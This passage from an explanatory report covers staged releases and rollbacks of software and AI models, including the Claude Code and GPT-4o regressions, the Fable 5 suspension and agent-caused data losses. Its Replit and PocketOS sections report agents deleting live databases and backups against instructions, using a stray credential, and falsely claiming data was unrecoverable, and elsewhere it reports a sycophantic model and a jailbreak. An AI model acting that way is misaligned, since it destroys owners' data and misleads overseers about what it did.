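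When recovery is this slow, staging is worthwhile even if faults are very rare. If each crashed machine cost its owner $100 and a first stage had reached only 8,000 machines, the loss would have been $0.8 million instead of $800 million. Even if delaying each file cost $40,000, staging would be worthwhile as long as at least one file in 20,000 had such a fault. The delay might well have cost less, because this was a regular update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

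CrowdStrike decided to release the file everywhere at once, but its customers had to repair the machines. A supplier that counts only its own losses will stage its releases too little. CrowdStrike has since added stages with a waiting time after each, and it lets customers choose when and where they receive these files. A hospital can now wait a day, though this leaves it exposed to new attacks for a day longer.

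### When a fix takes six days

Urgent fixes can also move too slowly, as one did at Microsoft. *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (Reuters, 2026) describes internal memos in which executives criticised the company's engineering. Reuters obtained them after Microsoft's email service failed for about a day on 12 and 13 November 2026. In one memo, about a separate incident, Jason Henderson, who runs the group responsible for the core Microsoft 365 services, wrote that an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach "worldwide saturation". For the most urgent security problems, he wanted to get from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour, and he admitted that Microsoft could not yet do it. Microsoft has separately set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour.

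With the numbers from the first example, a five-day delay would cost $1.2 million. It would be worthwhile only if the fix had at least a 12% chance of containing a serious fault, and engineers with that little confidence in a fix should test it more before releasing it. Henderson's quoted remarks don't show how much of the five or six days was deliberate observation. If a fix mostly sat in queues or waited for slow machinery, Microsoft bore the cost of the delay without the protection that observing the fix would have provided.

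An hour leaves room for some stages. On a busy service, three ten-minute stages would catch most crashes and large increases in errors, but they would miss memory leaks and other problems that develop slowly. If the hour starts at detection, it also has to cover diagnosis, writing the fix and testing it, so Microsoft may have little time left for stages.

A slower rollout would probably not have prevented the November outage either. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, Microsoft's post-incident report traced the outage to a defect in a change enabled in July. The defect caused no noticeable harm until several conditions coincided in November, and few companies would hold a change back for four months.

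### Did faster patching cause the outages of November 2026?

Microsoft's outage was the first of several in six days. The L.A. Times, Deutscher (2026) in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, and Head Topics in *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* collected the organisations' differing explanations.

| Organisation | Start of outage | Public explanation |
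|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A latent defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Data overload and instability after the installation of a router |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A technical issue |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | An internal software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | An unspecified internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | A technical issue affecting sign-ins |
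| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Degradation during scheduled routine maintenance |

US officials offered a broader explanation for the outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said organisations were patching flaws on a much larger scale than before, which was causing disruption. Senator Mark Warner blamed AI for the pressure, because it finds flaws in many systems at once and their owners then rush to repair them. Clayton also told Congress there was no indication that the outages were related. His two statements are compatible if he meant that many organisations were separately making the same kind of mistake.

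The volume of patches has grown. The security firm Qualys, cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed that November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. In the same article, Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, says emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

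More patches would mean more failures even if nobody rushed. If a company makes 100 changes a month and one in 1,000 causes a serious outage, it has one about every ten months. At 2,000 changes a month and the same failure rate, it has two a month. But one patch often fixes many flaws, so fixing twenty times as many flaws may not require twenty times as many patches.

The evidence about the individual outages is thin. The clearest claim is about the NSA. According to Head Topics, Clayton said on television that some systems had failed to come back up after patches for flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language in which AI had recently found serious weaknesses. He said this had happened at the NSA. The agency's phrase "routine maintenance" is compatible with his account, although it doesn't suggest an emergency. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays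 a report that banks also blamed rushed fixes, but JPMorgan's public explanation mentioned only a software bug.

Microsoft's case fits the theory poorly. Its defective change was a network fix from the summer that failed months after installation, and the company did not disclose what the fix was for. The FAA blamed a router, but its account kept changing, and four days after the outage the Transportation Secretary said the root cause was still unclear.

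T.J. Marlin, who runs a company called Guardrail Technologies, told the L.A. Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to something shared, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Whether coincidence is improbable depends on how many organisations would make the news if they failed. If there are 200, and each has one newsworthy outage a year at a random time, the chance that seven or more fail in a given six-day period is about 5%, so it would happen about three times a year. With only 50, it would almost never happen. This calculation ignores severity, and the Microsoft and FAA outages were exceptionally bad, but reporters were looking for more failures by the time United lost some of its pilots' applications for 30 minutes.

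Patching probably contributed to some of these outages, most likely the NSA's. Investigators would need the other organisations' change records to see what each had changed, whether the change was a security fix, and whether anyone had shortened the usual tests or stages to release it faster.

### Do AI-written changes need slower stages?

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out or seeing their accounts and product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the *Financial Times* and CNBC found in internal documents. A staff briefing for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive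 in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

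Amazon disputes much of this. In the correction Roytburg quotes, the company says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and says the meeting was a routine weekly review.

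The accounts conflict less than they seem to. "AI-assisted" is a much broader term than "AI-written", since it also covers a change made by an engineer who follows an agent's advice but uses no AI-written code. Staff might have deleted the line because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. But Amazon and the press contradict each other directly on the approval rule, and the public record doesn't settle who is right.

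If Amazon's account is correct, a rule that slowed down only AI-written code would not have caught the one incident that involved AI, because the engineer would presumably have labelled the change as their own. A rule based on blast radius, such as extra approval for any change to checkout, would have applied regardless of who or what wrote the change.

Whether AI wrote a change still matters if that affects the likelihood of a serious fault. If AI-written changes are twice as likely to contain one, the stages in the first example save $198,000 instead of $99,000, and engineers should accept a delay of up to 19.8 hours instead of 9.9. A fault may also take longer to repair if nobody on the team understands the code. If AI lets a team make three times as many changes at the same fault rate, the team will have three times as many faults, and more of its releases will overlap.

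Amazon and the press disagree about incident counts, which can't show whether AI-assisted changes fail more often. If AI tools help with 60% of a company's changes, about 60% of its incidents will involve those tools even if they don't affect the risk. Calculating failure rates also requires the number of changes made with and without AI, which neither the press accounts nor Amazon's quoted correction includes.

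Even a company with good records would struggle to measure a modest difference in incident rates between AI-written and ordinary changes. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary changes caused an incident, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 AI-written ones, the company would need about 78,000 changes of each kind to detect the difference reliably, by the same formula that gives the size of a canary. Engineers also choose which jobs to give to an AI. Its changes will look safer than they are if it gets the routine jobs, and less safe if engineers turn to it when they are hurried or lack the skills for the job. A company could avoid this bias by randomly assigning jobs to engineers or the AI.

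A higher incident rate would justify longer stages only if the extra faults appear during them. If AI-written code tends to fail under conditions that ordinary requests never create, as Google's policy code did, engineers would do better to spend the extra time on tests and review.

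## How are changes to an AI model or its instructions staged and withdrawn?

Engineers who change a language model find out what they have changed mostly by watching how it answers. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers (its *weights*) set by training, and nobody can spot a bug by reading them, as a reviewer sometimes can with a code change.

### What can change behind one product name

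A product such as ChatGPT, or Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has several other parts that affect the answers. The *system prompt* contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. A reasoning setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Serving software runs the weights on many machines. A surrounding program, the *harness*, controls which tools the model can use and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. The company can change any of these overnight under the same product name.

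A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

Some requests never reach the model the customer chose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. These passed requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. But aicentral reports in the newsletter *Grounded* that another safeguard, which gave no notice, was designed to weaken Fable's answers to requests that looked like work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, and developers found it within hours. Within two days Anthropic apologised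 and promised to make all such fallbacks visible. A customer who tested Fable on such work in those first days could easily have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness in the model.

### Why a decline is harder to detect than an error

A monitoring system can count crashes because they produce errors, but it records a model's poor answer as a success. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a problem. Many requests, such as one for a business plan, have no single right answer to compare the model's answer with. Companies therefore use *evaluations*, which are collections of test tasks that they know how to grade, but these cover only a small part of what customers use the model for.

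Small declines also take many answers to detect. If a change reduces the share of tasks a model solves from 80% to 77%, engineers need about 2,900 tasks per version to detect it, according to the formula for sizing a canary. They can use fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. With live users they may need far more, because most people never rate an answer. If users rate one answer in 100, collecting 2,900 ratings takes 290,000 answers.

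### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Release | Reversal or fix | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Code deletes old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
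| System prompt tells the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately traded some capability for speed by lowering the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The tests were right that capability would fall and speed would rise, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most users left it at medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default.

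Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make resuming the session faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

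Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of automated test all missed the bug. Staff who used Claude Code missed it too, because it affected only sessions that had sat idle and because two unrelated experiments interfered. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

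Each deletion caused by the bug made the next request miss the cache, a store of already processed text that makes follow-up requests cheaper. Engineers could have counted these misses without judging any answers. Anthropic believes the misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. If engineers had released the change to a canary group and compared cache misses in resumed sessions, they would probably have noticed the bug quickly.

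The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool uses to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Engineers didn't remove the prompt's lines to see what each one did until the investigation, when they used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The company doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and in a large set one may fall by 3% by chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely.

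The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that the fault was in the harness, not the models. Companies whose programs called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

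Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout would have helped most with the first two changes, because it would have provided a comparison group. Weeks of waiting had not revealed the problem with the third change, which the broader evaluations found. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed a warning while the decline was happening, and Anthropic's explanation came seven weeks after the first change.

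### OpenAI's flattering update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that its trial users liked. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well in most evaluations and in an *A/B test*, a canary that compares users' responses to the two versions. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users had responded well.

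OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It then used the same ratings as part of the A/B test. A larger canary would have made OpenAI more confident of the wrong conclusion. To catch the fault, the company needed a measure that the training had not already raised, such as having graders check whether the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

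OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, then withdrew it in two steps. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. By then some users had had access to the flattering version for four days or more, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

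Changing the prompt first was sensible because new instructions reach users much faster than different weights. But a short instruction can also do damage, as Claude Code's word limits show, so an emergency prompt needs testing too and should be removed once the old model is restored.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback. These volunteers may describe problems that can't be expressed in a rating, but they are unlikely to be typical users.

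### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI chose when to withdraw its update and had a version to go back to. Anthropic had much less choice with Fable 5. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

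The order was an export control, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) connects the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

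Customers had little warning. IsDown (2026), a site that copies suppliers' status notices, lists the suspension notice at 8:50 pm. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 pm that Friday, 69 minutes after the notice. The error message said to use Opus 4.8 but did not switch him to it, so a program that requested Fable by name would have kept failing until someone changed the name or the program's own fallback took over.

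Many firms buy the model through another company, which then has to tell them when the model is withdrawn. Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The hosting company Netlify passes its customers' requests on to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) dates Netlify's notice to 4:25 am Eastern time, almost six and a half hours after Willison lost access. Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, although Fable was still unavailable.

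### What a withdrawal needs

Opus 4.8 was a good fallback because it was already running for paying customers. A company that has retired its old model has to load the weights onto machines again before using it. Even a running model may lack capacity. If Opus 4.8 had been at 80% of its capacity and Fable's traffic had been half of Opus 4.8's, the combined load would have been 120%. Fable's machines were now free, but engineers would have needed time to prepare them for Opus 4.8. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's access ended. That may be a coincidence, since IsDown lists no cause and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week.

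Customers' own instructions also have to work with the old model. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's advice at Fable's launch that prompts for earlier models were often too prescriptive for it and that users should consider removing older instructions. A firm that took this advice and then went back to Opus 4.8 might have deleted instructions that Opus still needed. Most firms would still have had the old prompt after three days, but after a year they might have lost it or changed so much else that it no longer worked. A firm can protect itself by storing the model's name, prompt and settings as a last known good configuration, and by periodically running its own evaluations on both models. An older model from the same supplier may still share some of the newer one's errors.

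Notice matters most to firms that did not know they depended on the model. After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised companies to find out how widely their tools used AI models and what they would need to keep operating. A company can check for these dependencies before an emergency by searching its code for model names and asking its suppliers which models they use.

Mythos 5 and Fable returned in stages. Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. Fable followed worldwide on 1 July, after a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the government (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For the first week, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

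The returning product behaved differently because Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude automatically reruns a blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation. A firm that had tested Fable on its coding work in June could therefore get some answers from Opus in July, and needed to repeat its tests.

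### The deployment-corrections proposals

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, had described how to prepare for such withdrawals almost three years earlier. They argued that tests before release would miss some catastrophic risks, and that users could make a model more capable after release, for instance by connecting it to new tools. AI companies would therefore need ways to restrict a model that people were already using. They proposed five:

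- blocking some users, or serving only approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing or filtering particular capabilities;
- prohibiting some uses, such as those where a failure could injure people;
- shutting the model down.

A company could combine them. In one hypothetical case, a developer limits use of a misused model for everyone except emergency services and energy companies it has approved in advance.

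Much of the proposal concerns preparing for an emergency. The company sets the thresholds for acting and decides who may act. In another invented case, the leader of the security team shuts the model down on their own authority at five in the morning, while the security chief and the chief executive are asleep. The company also agrees on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, with each customer whose failure could hurt people. It writes these plans into its contracts and contacts those customers first.

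O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate to withdraw a model, because a shutdown breaks customers' applications and drives those customers to competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. A model that has been part of hospital software for two years would be far harder to withdraw.

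AI companies now use several of these measures, though some were in use before the paper appeared (OpenAI had already blocked users in Italy), and nothing shows that the paper caused the rest. Fable's classifiers filter capabilities and send blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic has proposed scoring each *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around safeguards, by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports day and night. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that such corrections depend on continuous logging, and Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

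There is less evidence that the companies can restrict particular users or protect firms that depend on their models. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that companies might struggle to identify people who use a model through someone else's product. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so an order about foreign nationals also cut off every American user. In its posts about the suspension, Anthropic directed everyone to the same older models and mentioned no separate plan for safety-critical customers, though such plans may exist in private contracts.

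### Staging by who gets access

The canary releases at Airbnb and Nubank began with a small share of ordinary users because the teams wanted to know how the changes would work for everyone. When a company is worried about misuse, it can instead choose the first users based on who they are.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by capability as well as by customer because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI therefore made it the first model in its "Critical" class for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.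 Fortune (2026) adds that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. The general release began on 3 September with businesses, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes two similar releases that April. Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations that manage critical infrastructure, and OpenAI offered vetted security firms and researchers a model that refused fewer of their requests.

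A head start helps defenders only if it is long enough for them to fix flaws. One urgent fix at Microsoft took five to six days to reach all its systems, so a business-only stage of two or three days would leave many flaws open. A trial among vetted defenders also reveals little about misuse after a wide release, even if it passes without incident, because the group should include no attackers, whereas a random 1% of users will include about 1% of the attackers. The small group does make withdrawal easier, because the company knows who the users are and can phone them.

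The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models. A company can limit access to vetted users, widen it based on monitoring results, or initially withhold the weights from public download.

The last of these options matters because a company can't withdraw weights once it has published them. A user who downloads the file can run the model on their own machines, copy it and pass it on. The developer can delete the original and change the licence, but it can't disable the copies or make anyone install a safer version. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limited their proposals to models that people use through a developer's own service, and called such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. Leaked weights can't be withdrawn either. In one of their hypothetical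 cases, people use a leaked model to work out attacks on a second company's model, and the second company has to withdraw its own.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. This benefits a firm that depends on the model, because no supplier can shut off a copy that the firm runs itself. But it also means that the developer has to do all its staging before publication. The developer can offer the model through its own service for some months, while it can still restrict or remove it, and publish the weights only if it finds no problem that would require withdrawing the model.

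## What can a rollback undo after software or an AI agent has acted?

Restoring an earlier version of a program or model changes what it will do next, but not what it has already done. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records and pays an invoice twice, restoring the old version doesn't recover the records or the second payment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the same warning about agents that rewrite their own prompts and memory.

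To recover fully, engineers may need to restore the program (including its settings and any model it uses), repair the data it stored, and deal with its effects outside the system, such as emails and payments. Restoring the program is usually the easiest because companies keep old versions, but it can fail if the new version has changed the data.

### When old code cannot read new data

According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle to a rollback at Amazon is a change of *protocol*, the agreed format in which programs store data or send each other messages. Suppose a new version starts compressing data before writing it to disk. The old version doesn't decompress data, so after a rollback it can't read what the new version wrote.

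Data problems can start before a rollback, because both versions run at once during a staged rollout and often share a data store. If a service writes 1,000 records per second and a 1% canary uses a new format that the old version can't read, in 20 minutes the canary writes 12,000 records that the other 99% of machines can't read. After the canary is rolled back, no machine can read them.

Amazon addresses this by splitting the change into two releases. In AWS's example, a service's owners want to switch the format of its stored data from XML to JSON.

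| Version | Reads | Writes | Can engineers return to the version before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | |
| V2, "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| V3, "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because V2 can read JSON |

Engineers first release V2 to every server. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so the engineers have to check that every server is running V2. A server still on V1 would fail as soon as it tried to read a JSON record.

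They then wait, usually for a few days. Once V3 has written any JSON, they can roll back to V2 but no longer to V1, so they want to find any fault in V2 before they release V3. During the V3 rollout, some servers write JSON and others still write XML, which is harmless because all the servers can read both formats.

After V3 is running everywhere, the service still has to read XML because the old records are in that format. Engineers can remove XML support only after a program has rewritten every old record in JSON. The whole switch may take weeks instead of an afternoon. Engineers can make a smaller change, such as adding a field, in one release if programs ignore fields they don't recognise and keep them when they save a record.

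Even changing one number in a program can block a rollback. AWS describes two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if none arrives in time. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers on the old version will start dropping connections to it. The same two steps work here. The first release makes every server wait up to ten seconds for a signal, and the second makes them send it every ten seconds.

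Because reviewers easily miss such faults in the code, Amazon's engineers test the rollback itself. They upgrade about half of a test fleet, then the rest, and then return it all to the old version, running realistic traffic throughout. They had missed faults in earlier tests that used only one server per service or upgraded every server at once, because the two versions never ran side by side. The team behind Amazon's DynamoDB database service also rolls back on purpose before every deployment. The team warns, in a passage quoted by Willison (2022), that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade.

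### Four actions by one agent

Restoring damaged data is harder than keeping it readable, because good data has usually arrived since the damage. Suppose a faulty release corrupts 200 existing orders over six hours, while customers place 5,000 new ones. Restoring the whole database from a backup made just before the release would repair the 200 orders but lose the 5,000 new ones. Engineers can avoid that loss by restoring the backup into a separate database and copying back only the 200 orders, but they need a record of which orders the release changed.

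An agent can cause all of these problems in one job. For example, a wholesaler's agent that gives a discount to the wrong customer might edit a price file, change the customer's terms in a database table, email the customer the new terms and pay a $400 rebate.

| Action | After the mistake | What the firm needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the file | Restore it | A saved copy |
| Changes the table | Restore the old values, unless someone has changed them again since | A backup, or a log of old values |
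| Sends the email | Nothing takes it back, so the firm can only prevent it | A delay before sending, or a person's approval |
| Pays $400 | Offset it by getting the money back | The payment's reference number, and a limit on what the agent may spend |

If an automated system sends a customer an incorrect email, a second email can correct the misunderstanding, but the customer has still read the first one. If the first email contained another customer's prices, the correction doesn't undo the disclosure. A mistaken payment to a customer is easier to reverse, though recovering the money may take days, incur a fee and depend on the customer's cooperation.

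A *compensating action* offsets an earlier action. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method they called a saga, in which each step of a long job has its own compensating action. If the job fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the method to AI agents. In the wholesaler's case, the order matters if the table contains the payment's reference number, because restoring the table first would erase the number the firm needs to recover the money.

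Compensating actions can fail too. The firm's bank may be offline, or a crash may cause the system to request the money twice. The AAM/5C model therefore tests each compensating action in an isolated environment, along with the rest of the plan, before the agent proposes it.

### Replit, July 2025

Firms sometimes don't find out what they can restore until an agent has destroyed something. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain descriptions. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

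When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked after all. None of the accounts disputes that the database was recoverable, but they differ on how it was restored. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restore from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", a model's tendency to make things up.

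A false claim that deleted data can't be recovered can do as much harm as the deletion, because an owner who believes it may rebuild the data by hand or let the backups expire. According to its *Data recovery* page, Replit now keeps seven days of history for a live database on one of its paid plans, so a customer who gave up for a week would lose the chance to restore it. Replit also warns that restoring the live database does not restore the application, which customers have to recover separately.

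Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, an agent destroyed backups as well as data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also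 allowed deletions.

The volume held the live database and its attached backups, and one request deleted both without confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but his customers had no record of the bookings, and he spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

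The PocketOS deletion could be undone. Crane's post, which millions of people saw, describes three months of reservations as gone, but he wrote it before the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive with restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, says the customer is back "with all their data". Crane and Railway both confirm the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as recovered "apparently in full". PocketOS would still have had to merge in any bookings that its customers had entered over the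 weekend.

Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whatever backups the customer has set up. Abdelwahab says the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on screen. He does not say which copy Railway used.

*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a less fortunate case from eleven days earlier, in which another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same kind of request and asked Railway for any surviving copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway already kept disaster backups for everyone, that data may have been recoverable too, and either the employee didn't know about the backups or Railway used them only in exceptional cases. Such backups are a poor basis for a customer's recovery plan, because support staff may not offer them.

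### Who may delete the backups

PocketOS's agent could destroy the backups because the permission that let it delete the data also covered them. The simplest protection is to keep a copy in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can reach, including any it may find in a forgotten file. Telling the agent not to run destructive commands is a much weaker protection. Crane had rules against such commands, and the agent later listed them as rules it had broken.

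Crane and Railway disagree about how much the token was to blame. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious in the process for creating a token.

Railway now also waits 48 hours before deleting backups or carrying out deletions requested directly by programs, which used to take effect at once. Its website already had this delay so that customers could change their minds. The change would have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane noticed the loss quickly. But a firm could still lose a rarely used database if its agent deleted it at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

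Lemkin's agent wrongly said that data was unrecoverable, while Crane's mistook a destructive request for a harmless one. A model can give a confident answer about backups without checking the backup system. Fortune quotes Lemkin as saying that he would now challenge such a claim. To check the claim, someone has to list the backups directly, restore one into an empty database, and compare it with records from another source. Counting the rows is not enough because the rows may be made up. The Register reports that Lemkin also complained that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

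### How agent checkpoints work

More often an agent fails partway through a long job without destroying anything, and starting again would waste hours of work. Many agent systems therefore save *checkpoints*, records of the agent's state to which it can return. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve such systems and found three kinds of checkpoint:

- LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's conversation, memory and progress through the task, but not the files it is working on.
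- Hermes and Cline save the project files. Cline can restore the files, the task history or both.
- E2B saves a whole isolated computer, including its files, memory and running programs.

None of them saves the state of the outside world. If an agent returns to a checkpoint from before a payment, its records will show the payment as not yet made, although the money has already left the account.

To measure how often this kind of mismatch occurs, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of these five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and compared what followed with the original run. They found five types of failure, and a single run could have several.

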